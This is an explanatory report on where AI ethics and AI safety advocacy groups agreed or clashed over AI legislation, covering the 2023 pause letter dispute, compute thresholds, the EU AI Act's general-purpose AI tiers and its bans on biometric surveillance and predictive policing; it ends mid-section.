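# AI legislation on which ethics and safety groups aligned or split, from the EU AI Act to SB 1047 and after

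## Who the ethics groups and safety groups are, and how their positions are recorded

Artificial intelligence (AI) legislation governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. The European Commission proposed the first broad AI law, the EU AI Act, in April 2021, and the European Union adopted it in 2024. In the United States, most of the lawmaking has happened in the states. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by automated decision systems, New York passed one on developers of the largest models, and California legislators have contested bills on both subjects. Companies and nonprofit organisations lobbied on all of this legislation. Most of the nonprofits are either ethics groups or safety groups, which have different concerns.

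*AI ethics groups* are research institutes and digital-rights or civil-liberties organisations that work mainly on the harms of AI already in use, such as biased hiring tools or face recognition in public places. *AI safety groups* work mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, meaning mass casualties, loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction. *Public-interest allies* are unions and consumer, child-protection and democracy groups. They belong to neither camp but join coalitions with one or both.

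The ethics and safety groups both distrust the large AI companies and ask for audits and liability, so they could in principle want the same laws. They have sometimes signed the same letters, but at other times they have stayed away from each other's bills or attacked them.

### The organisations and their money

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017, says it targets commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and lack of public accountability. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year after her ouster from Google. According to TIME, DAIR studies the AI industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, and the ideas that motivate people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at almost any task. In Europe, the best-known ethics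 groups are European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of associations, and Access Now, which campaigns on digital rights worldwide.

Foundations pay for much of this work. AI Now takes no corporate money. DAIR started with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*. In 2026, a pool of ten foundations gave AI Now and DAIR $500,000 each, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

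The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is the most visible of the safety groups. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does technical research and trains people for the field. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies the federal and state governments on issues such as malicious use of AI and the security of computing hardware. The Future Society and the Secure AI Project are smaller policy organisations.

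The safety groups' money comes largely from a few people who made fortunes in technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as the institute's largest donor by far. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. FLI refuses money from Big Tech and from any company trying to build AGI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a $5.16 million grant to CAIS in November 2022. Open Philanthropy also paid for policy fellows in Washington. It worked for years mainly with the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

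Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who sits on FLI's board, is another regular donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $772,000 of his money for the CAIS Action Fund, $383,000 for the Secure AI Project and $336,000 for The Future Society.

These figures show that the camps draw on largely separate donors, though Tallinn's 2025 round had a "Fairness Track", whose evaluators recommended $1.8 million in grants, including $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University. The figures are not enough to tell which camp is richer. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, far more than any grant just mentioned, but $26.7 million of that was grants to other charities, and the big foundations support ethics groups through several programmes at once.

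The public-interest allies vary in type and focus. SEIU California is the state council of a service workers' union and is funded by members' dues. Common Sense Media campaigns on children and technology, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Indivisible CA StateStrong links local progressive groups.

Some organisations don't fit neatly into either camp, and Encode is the hardest to place. It began as Encode Justice in July 2020, when Sneha Revanur, aged 15, organised students against a California ballot measure that would have spread biased algorithms through the state's justice system, which is clearly an ethics cause. The group later added "potential catastrophic risk" to its list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties organisation, has announced that Encode chapters are among its allies, but Tallinn's 2025 funding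 round also allocated $516,000 to Encode. By 2026, according to Qureshi, Encode led a coalition of conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and safety researchers.

Mozilla is also hard to classify because its foundation belongs to the pool of funders that supports AI Now and DAIR, but Mozilla makes software and has its own stake in open-source AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London has studied both face recognition and the regulation of *foundation models*, models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.

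### The public quarrel of 2023

In spring 2023 the two camps argued publicly over *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as well as people from outside the safety camp, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

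The first source FLI's letter cited for its claim that AI poses profound risks was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru and others. Its authors were displeased, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

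On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered FLI's letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accusing FLI of fearmongering and hype. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. They traced this talk to *longtermism*, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. They also named three present harms that in their view the letter did not address: worker exploitation and data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

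That last charge is partly fair. The FLI letter doesn't mention the people who label data or the artists whose work ends up in training sets. But its signatories asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her co-authors endorsed the remark about tech leaders and the letter's proposal for watermarking. The two texts overlapped on some policy, but their authors disagreed about what the danger was and who was responsible for it.

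The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied the same day in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers "deeply concerning" and pointed to FLI's support for the EU AI Act. They wrote that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". They responded to concerns about hype by conceding that they might be wrong about AGI, but said the consequences would be profound if they were right.

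Two months later, on 30 May, CAIS published a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, this time including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence proposed no policy, which probably helps explain why so many executives could sign it.

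The executives' signatures gave critics a new objection. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled an argument by its columnist Brian Merchant that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The same article reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, since a company that asks for rules tends to get a say when legislators write them. The Open Philanthropy grant accounts for a good part of CAIS's money but does not explain why the executives signed.

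The safety camp made a milder complaint about the other side, that it was short-sighted, and named nobody. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, observed that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. The center added that society must also deal with the harms people already feel. The ethics groups had already answered the charge of short-sightedness in the March statement, which argued that the race to build ever larger systems is a set of business decisions and that regulating those businesses is the way to protect people, now and later.

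Another source of distrust is the critique of TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined in 2023. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, it stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of beliefs, which they link to eugenics, drives much of the effort to build AGI. Many safety groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, so anyone who accepts the critique has a reason to keep away from safety groups whatever a bill contains.

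### Rules on models, rules on uses

Mitchell had also raised a practical objection, asking what counts as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power. Legislators have since written much the same idea into law.

A *use-based rule* attaches a duty or a ban to a particular application. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The law applies regardless of the size of the model behind the tool. A *model-based rule* applies to a model's developer, regardless of how customers later use the model. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required the developer of a sufficiently large model to assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack with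 mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

"Sufficiently large" is where the *compute threshold* comes in. It counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer spends on training a model, and the law applies above a set number. Engineers commonly estimate the count as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. The product is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 line in the EU AI Act and below the 10^26 line in SB 1047, so the same model would face extra duties in Brussels and none in Sacramento.

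Legislative staff knew that the number measures the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, warns that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove capable of critical harm, while models trained with 10^26 might turn out harmless.

Fine-tuning, the additional training of a finished model, is a worse problem for the method. The committee's staff noted that leaked specifications suggested GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI says a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 extra examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A few hours of cheap retraining may therefore matter more than the number of operations would suggest.

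Ethics groups and safety groups don't divide neatly into supporters of use-based rules and supporters of model-based rules. In their March 2023 statement, Gebru and colleagues asked for a law requiring the builders of AI systems to disclose their training data and model architectures, which is a duty on developers. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the Gebru and Torres paper, reports an objection to systems with "undefined" applications, which are hard to regulate with rules that apply only to specific uses. Trade associations, as well as civil-rights groups, can prefer use-based rules. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, criticized SB 1047 because it "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications".

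### Reading the record

Evidence of who backed what comes in several forms of unequal quality. A joint letter, such as the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI, ties its signatories to one exact text. In October 2023 Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) jointly asked for three US policies against "both present harms and emerging threats", in the words of the title listed in *FLI Open Letters*. Committee testimony is more revealing, because legislators can ask questions. Press statements take the least effort to make, and organisations often issue them after the outcome is known.

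In California the most useful record is the register at the end of each committee analysis, where staff list every organisation that has sent in a position. The June 2024 register for SB 1047 has entries under all four possible positions.

| Position | Meaning | Organisations listed |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Backs the bill | 39, among them the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and SEIU California |
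| Support if amended | Backs the bill only if the author makes certain changes | EFF, Oakland Privacy |
| Oppose unless amended | Opposes the bill, but would drop its opposition after certain changes | BSA The Software Alliance, California Life Sciences |
| Opposition | Opposes the bill | 19, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet |

A register lists positions on one version of a bill at one date, without reasons, and organisations change their positions as the text changes. In June 2024 the committee's staff quoted supporters and opponents at some length but nobody from the "support if amended" column, so EFF's conditions have to come from EFF's own letters. Names can also be inconsistent within a document. One co-sponsor appears as Economic Security California Action at the front of the analysis and as Economic Security Project Action in the register at the back.

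Neither AI Now nor DAIR appears in any of the four columns, but their absence doesn't show opposition. A research institute might send no letter because it has no staff in Sacramento or because other bills matter more to it. US tax law also limits how much lobbying AI Now may do, because it is a 501(c)(3) charity. The CAIS Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) organisation and doesn't face that limit. Safety groups with a lobbying arm will therefore appear in registers more often than ethics groups that mainly publish research, even where they agree.

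The European Union has no equivalent. Its Transparency Register lists lobbying organisations, their budgets and the files they work on, but not whether they support or oppose each file, so the evidence of their positions on EU legislation comes mostly from letters and position papers.

An ally's signature also can't be counted as an ethics group's. SEIU California's signature beside the CAIS Action Fund's shows that a large union wanted SB 1047 to pass, but we can establish where AI Now or DAIR stood on the bill only from their own statements.

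## The fight over general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission wrote its April 2021 draft of the AI Act as a product-safety law, in which a company's duties depended on what its system was for. A tool for screening job applicants counted as *high-risk*. Title III, Chapter 2 of the draft required its *provider*, the company that put it on the market, to manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, and test for accuracy and robustness. The provider of a spam filter had almost no duties.

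*General-purpose AI*, the EU's term for AI that can serve many tasks, including some it was not built for, did not fit this scheme. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write adverts, summarise notes or sort CVs, but OpenAI had not built it for any one of these tasks. Because it had no intended purpose, it could not be classed as high-risk. If a small firm turned GPT-3 into a CV screener, that firm became the provider and was responsible for training data it had never seen.

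The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began working on the gap in the second half of 2021, when its Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose AI. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), includes the institute's own draft of three articles. FLI wanted providers to comply fully with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the rest of Chapter 2 "to the fullest extent possible". An outside body would certify each system before release. FLI drew part of its reasoning from ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation, which had warned that small businesses would otherwise carry the whole burden.

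The software industry, by contrast, wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act altogether. Ten European trade associations asked the EU for this in September 2022, according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). They said including general-purpose AI would be a "fundamental departure" from the law's original aim and would hurt open-source developers in particular.

### The joint letter of October 2022

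On 25 October 2022, ten organisations sent Members of the European Parliament the *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). Eight of them were digital-rights and civil-liberties groups: Access Now, EDRi, Panoptykon from Poland, Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands, Homo Digitalis from Greece, Electronic Frontier Norway, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The other two were FLI and The Future Society.

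They named four harms that general-purpose systems had already caused, each with a footnote:

- Extremist content: researchers had got GPT-3 to produce it.
- Self-harm: the health company Nabla tried GPT-3 as a medical chatbot, and it encouraged a mock patient to commit suicide.
- Anti-Muslim bias: another research team found that GPT-3 tended to associate Muslims with violence.
- Data leaks: South Korea's privacy regulator had fined Scatter Lab, whose chatbot gave away personal details.

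The signatories came closest to the usual concerns of a safety group when they warned of a trend towards "more general and capable systems". They did not mention extinction, weapons or AI escaping human control.

The documents suggest that the list of harms came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rather than from the rights groups. All four harms appear in nearly the same words in FLI's May paper, and the page for *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022) lists the institute as the author. The signatories also took their definition of general-purpose AI from a paper that FLI's Risto Uuk had published with four colleagues three weeks earlier. FLI may have chosen harms that it expected legislators to take seriously, but it had published them in its own name five months before it had any co-signatories to satisfy.

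The main argument for putting duties on the providers of general-purpose models was that they control the models. There are only a handful of providers, and they have the money, the computers and the best researchers. Several hundred applications can rely on one model, and all of them will inherit its flaws. A company that builds on the model usually can't change how it behaves or examine its data, and doesn't know what design choices went into it. If the law puts the duties on that company, the provider doesn't have to fix a flaw that only it can fix.

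The signatories wanted downstream companies to stay responsible for whatever depends on the particular use, such as human oversight, logging and extra testing. This was their answer to the industry's best argument, that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general tool.

The joint text was stricter than FLI's on providers' duties, calling for them to comply with all of Chapter 2 without FLI's earlier qualifier. It was looser on who would check compliance, because it did not repeat FLI's call for an outside certifier.

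### The brief of April 2023

The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. It accepted that providers of general-purpose AI should have duties, but left the Commission to work out most of them later. Article 4c of its text exempted any provider whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless the provider had good reason to expect misuse.

Four months later a group led by staff of AI Now and DAIR attacked that exemption. Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, called it a "dangerous loophole" and compared it to privacy notices, which let companies avoid responsibility because hardly anyone reads or understands them. Gebru was a co-author. The brief came out three weeks after FLI's pause letter but was not a reply to it. Myers West told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose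 AI as Serious Risk*, that the discussions had begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Kak and her co-authors agreed with the October signatories that the law must cover developers, but they put more weight on how companies build the models. A developer might assemble an image dataset by scraping people's photographs without consent, and a face recognition tool trained on it might later misidentify suspects from a minority group. Unlike the misidentification, the scraping does harm before anyone uses the model, so no rule on applications can cover it. They also argued that if duties begin at the application, a developer can sell an unlabelled model and profit from whatever others do with it without being accountable for any of it.

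Their definition was deliberately wide. They worried that legislators would write a law about chatbots because chatbots were in the news. They wanted the law to cover face analysis, speech recognition and even the less prominent statistical models that predict patients' health risks or allocate welfare benefits.

Kak and colleagues also argued that there was no settled way to evaluate a language model, and that a law endorsing narrow benchmarks would produce a "superficial checkbox exercise". An average score can hide poor performance on a smaller group. Suppose that 90% of the faces in a test set belong to one group, which the system identifies correctly 99% of the time, and 10% belong to another, which it identifies correctly 70% of the time. The overall score is about 96%, and the system passes. Kak and colleagues wanted standard documentation, evaluation across many kinds of harm, and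 a say for civil society and independent researchers in what the evaluations should be.

More than 50 people and institutions signed, including people from both camps, which is surprising given how the camps were talking about each other that spring. Gebru had accused FLI of fearmongering two weeks earlier, and Hendrycks published the statement on extinction six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed, as did four people from The Future Society and six from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group close to the safety camp. The safety people all signed as individuals, however, and no safety organisation was among the nine institutional signatories, which included AI Now, DAIR, Mozilla and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch.

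### The Future of Life Institute's proposals for the trilogue

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b would have required every provider of a *foundation model*, before release, to check its data, involve independent experts, register the model, and identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative AI would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Parliament, Council and Commission then entered the *trilogue*, the closed negotiations that produce the final text of an EU law.

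In *FLI Position Paper*, FLI's Brakel and Uuk (2023) made clause-by-clause proposals for these talks. They supported Article 28b and wanted it to cover all general-purpose AI. They asked for a new clause, 28b(5), requiring providers to check, as banks do, who their customers were and what they were doing with the model. They also wanted the Council's Article 4c deleted, for much the same reason as the AI Now and DAIR authors.

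| | October 2022 letter | April 2023 brief | FLI, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Systems that can do "a range of distinct tasks" | A wide class, including face and speech recognition | Systems with many distinct tasks, to catch "only the most disruptive" |
| Providers' duties | All of Title III, Chapter 2 | Documentation and scrutiny of data and design; no list of articles | Article 28b for all general-purpose AI, plus customer checks |
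| Evaluation | Accuracy and robustness tests | No narrow benchmarks; methods open to wide consultation | Certification by an outside body, using a range of benchmarks |
| Disclaimers | Not mentioned | No exemption | Delete Article 4c |
| Downstream companies | Keep duties tied to their own use | Accountable for the context of use | Same, and report failures to the provider |

The texts are closest on who should bear the duties and furthest apart on evaluation. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to test models for unethical behaviour and risks to society as a whole, as well as for "dangerous capabilities" and possible use as weapons. They mentioned chemical, biological and cyber weapons, which the October signatories had not. Kak and her colleagues feared something close to a pass mark on such tests. Both groups wanted outsiders to examine the models. The Mozilla Foundation, which had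 signed the brief, told Parliament's negotiators that existing benchmarks often come from the model developers and asked for experts without ties to industry.

The row on scope obscures another disagreement. The brief called for the law to cover mundane systems already in use, while FLI wanted it to cover systems that did not yet exist, including ones that plan over long periods or carry out actions such as making chemicals. A very broad definition would satisfy both, but negotiators would have to choose between these priorities once they began to sort models by importance.

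### Tiers, and the revolt of November 2023

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (September 2023) proposed regulating general-purpose AI in three tiers. The roughly ten providers of the most advanced models would have the full set of duties, about 14 providers of other general-purpose models would have some of them, and more than 400 makers of generative AI systems would have fewer still. The plan separated the tiers by how general a model's capabilities were, using training compute as a proxy until someone found a better measure.

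FLI may not have been on the same side. In July it had argued against splitting general-purpose AI into classes, because companies would arrange their business to fall into the class with lighter rules. It was objecting to Parliament's distinction between foundation models and other general-purpose systems, not to a compute threshold, but it had not asked for a threshold either.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) contains a more cautious proposal. Much like FLI, the institute wanted Article 28b to apply in full to every foundation model, with outside assessment before release. It said extra duties "could be considered" for the most significant models. Possible measures of significance included compute, the number of users, and the number of high-risk systems that relied on the model.

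In October the Spanish government, which then held the Council presidency, proposed its own tiers. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would face some transparency rules, and "very capable" ones would face more. The third tier was for general-purpose systems used at large scale.

AlgorithmWatch and Google both disliked this plan. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) makes the ethics side's fullest case against tiers based on size. AlgorithmWatch argued that compute and data describe a model, not its effect on society. It said that a large model trained on carefully chosen data may be safer than a small one, and that someone with bad intentions can do plenty of harm with an average model. It also objected that the Spanish text put off monitoring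 systemic risks until models became more powerful, which "diverts attention" from today's harms: the use of personal data, discrimination, the exploitation of data workers and damage to the environment.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) makes the same central point, that a model's size does not predict its risk. Google's lobbyists asked readers to imagine two models with equal compute, one with careful data governance and safety testing and one without. But they concluded that the law should regulate general-purpose AI only where somebody deploys it for a high-risk use, and leave the most advanced models to a code of practice. AlgorithmWatch instead wanted duties for all providers. Its *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which came out of a workshop with academics and other activists, recommends measures including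 impact assessments by both providers and deployers, explicit protection for workers, and a right for people to object to a system's use on them.

The talks broke down on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules on foundation models, under pressure from the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Jascha Bareis in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed that developers follow a code of conduct, publish information sheets on their models, and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". The 2021 draft had followed the same logic, which both camps had opposed for more than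 a year.

Both camps now defended the rules, though mostly in separate letters. AlgorithmWatch called the governments' conduct reckless on 20 November. The Future of Life Institute's *Miles Apart* (2023), published the next day, compared the rival texts and found that the joint paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models and fell below the standard of a recent White House executive order. A sentence in the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) about shielding Aleph Alpha and Mistral from "overregulation" matches AlgorithmWatch's almost word for word, so one side had evidently read the other's work.

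Other groups joined the criticism of the three governments. In Amnesty International's *France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (2023), its head, Agnès Callamard, accused them of bowing to the tech industry. The science and democracy organisation Atomium wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. According to Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, the AI safety campaign group Control AI released a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds of them wanted foundation models regulated. Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). So did a network of 15 associations of authors and translators, in Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*.

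The letters' influence is hard to judge. The Commission had already drafted a compromise that would require developers of the most powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. Fortune (2023) called this compromise "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands. On 7 December the law professor Philipp Hacker told journalists at the Science Media Center (2023) that the emerging deal was probably based on a Spanish proposal of 28 November. Negotiators reached the deal late on 8 December, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

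### The two tiers in the final Act

The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, with duties that apply however the models are later used. Under Article 53, every provider must write technical documentation, give downstream companies the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is in the upper tier.

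The upper tier is for models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below this threshold to the tier, based on criteria such as their number of business users, and can change the threshold as technology advances. Under Article 55, providers in this tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice details how providers can meet these obligations.

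These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission had adopted guidelines on their scope two weeks earlier, according to DLA Piper. The guidelines use a compute threshold for the lower tier too. A model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations.

Both camps got the principle they had asked for in October 2022, since developers now have duties of their own, but neither got the Chapter 2 requirements applied to all providers. Article 4c is gone, although Article 25 keeps a small part of it by letting the maker of an AI *system* avoid handing over documentation if it rules out high-risk uses.

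The ethics groups also got documentation and some disclosure of training data, which Gebru and her co-authors had called for in March 2023. They did not get impact assessments by every provider or the protections for data workers. In the Mozilla Foundation's announcement of the April brief, Amba Kak had said she wanted the Act to treat general-purpose models as "high risk", but it does not. The safety groups got mandatory testing and incident reports for the largest models. They did not get customer checks or certification by an outside body, so providers mostly evaluate their own models.

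Did the compute tier serve the safety groups better? On the distribution of duties, yes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate its training took

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

GPT-3, the model behind three of the four harms in the October letter, was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute that the final Act sets as its threshold for systemic risk. The provider of a model that size has to document it, but the chapter on general-purpose AI does not require the provider to look for anti-Muslim bias or reduce it unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. Parliament's Article 28b would have required the provider to do both.

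But the upper tier also covers harms short of catastrophe. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole", and recital 110 lists discrimination and threats to privacy alongside weapons and loss of control. An ethics group can therefore use the tier to demand work on bias in the largest models, which are also the ones that most people use. For the smaller models that a welfare office or a recruiter might buy, it has to rely on the Act's rules on high-risk uses.

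There is little evidence in the record for the stronger complaint, that safety groups traded away general duties to get their tier. The Future Society proposed compute as a proxy but kept duties for models below the top tier, and in July FLI asked for Article 28b to cover more models. The pressure to narrow the rules came from the three governments. Their countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so with one more member state they could have blocked the Act in the Council. By late November, the realistic alternative to two tiers was probably a code of conduct.

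The rights groups also had other priorities. When the trilogue began, the coalition behind Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* put surveillance, predictive policing and migration first. On 8 December, as the last session dragged on, 70 organisations sent the negotiators an urgent letter about police use of AI. The letter appears in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023).

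## Biometric surveillance and predictive policing bans in the EU AI Act

European rights groups were campaigning against AI surveillance before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act. They wanted outright bans, arguing that some uses of AI pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights. The bans the EU adopted, in Article 5 of the Act, give the police considerable latitude.

### What the campaigners wanted to ban

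*Remote biometric identification* means identifying people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. *Real-time* identification does this as people walk past. Police might use cameras in a railway station to alert them whenever someone on a watchlist goes by. *Retrospective* identification uses recordings, so police could identify people in last month's footage of a demonstration.

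Either way the software has to scan everyone, so even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station in a day, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. The police will get about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones.

*Emotion recognition* software infers how people feel from their faces, voices or other physical signs. A call centre might use it to check whether its staff sound cheerful. *Biometric categorisation* sorts people into groups by their physical features, for example by guessing from photographs which of them are gay. *Predictive policing* systems forecast where crime will happen or score individuals on how likely they are to commit it. A teenager might get a high score because of his neighbourhood and family before he has done anything wrong.

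### From Reclaim Your Face to Parliament's text

Twelve European groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020, according to EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020). In February 2021 the coalition, led by EDRi, started a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the European Commission must answer if enough people sign it. The coalition aimed to collect a million signatures from at least seven countries within a year, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021).

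The campaign collected 43,500 signatures in its first six weeks, according to a letter published by Statewatch (2021). By May 2022 it had a little over 70,000, about 7% of the target.

A ban had more support among politicians. In the open letter in Statewatch's *EU: MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2022), campaigners pointed out that Germany's governing coalition had called for an EU-wide ban, that Portugal had dropped a law that would have legalised some biometric mass surveillance practices, and that the Belgian parliament was considering a moratorium. Campaigners naturally pick encouraging examples, but three countries moving in the same direction probably influenced legislators more than the petition did.

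The Commission's draft of April 2021 banned real-time identification by police in public places, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and serious crimes. It did not ban emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or predictive policing. On 30 November 2021, a coalition of 114 organisations asked for broader bans in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The coalition had grown to 120 organisations by the time EDRi published *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021).

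Nine organisations drafted the statement: EDRi, Access Now, the Panoptykon Foundation, AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials, PICUM and ANEC. Fair Trials works on criminal justice, PICUM on the rights of undocumented migrants and ANEC on consumer standards, so the coalition extended well beyond digital-rights groups. The signatories wanted a longer list of bans in Article 5 and a way to add to it later, according to Access Now's press release, published by Scoop as *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*.

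A year later, Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab led another statement, *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* (2022), which 163 organisations and 29 individuals supported.

Parliament gave the campaigners much of what they wanted in its position of 14 June 2023. But the Council, which includes the governments that run the police, had kept exceptions for law enforcement in its own text. The two sides settled their differences in the December 2023 deal, which Parliament formally approved in March 2024 and the Council in May, according to European Sources Online. The table compares Parliament's position with the adopted text, which is available in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*.

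| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public places | Ban for everyone | Ban on use for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | Ban, except with a court's permission in a serious criminal case | No ban |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
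| Biometric categorisation | Ban where it uses or infers sensitive or protected characteristics | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for law enforcement |
| Predictive policing | Ban on profiling individuals or groups, including by location or past offences | Ban on predicting that a person will offend *solely* from profiling or personality traits |
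| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Ban | Ban |

### What the rights groups won and lost

The campaigners got four bans that were not in the Commission's draft, on scraping facial images, emotion recognition at work and in education, some biometric categorisation and some predictive policing. The scraping ban is the most clear-cut because it exempts no one.

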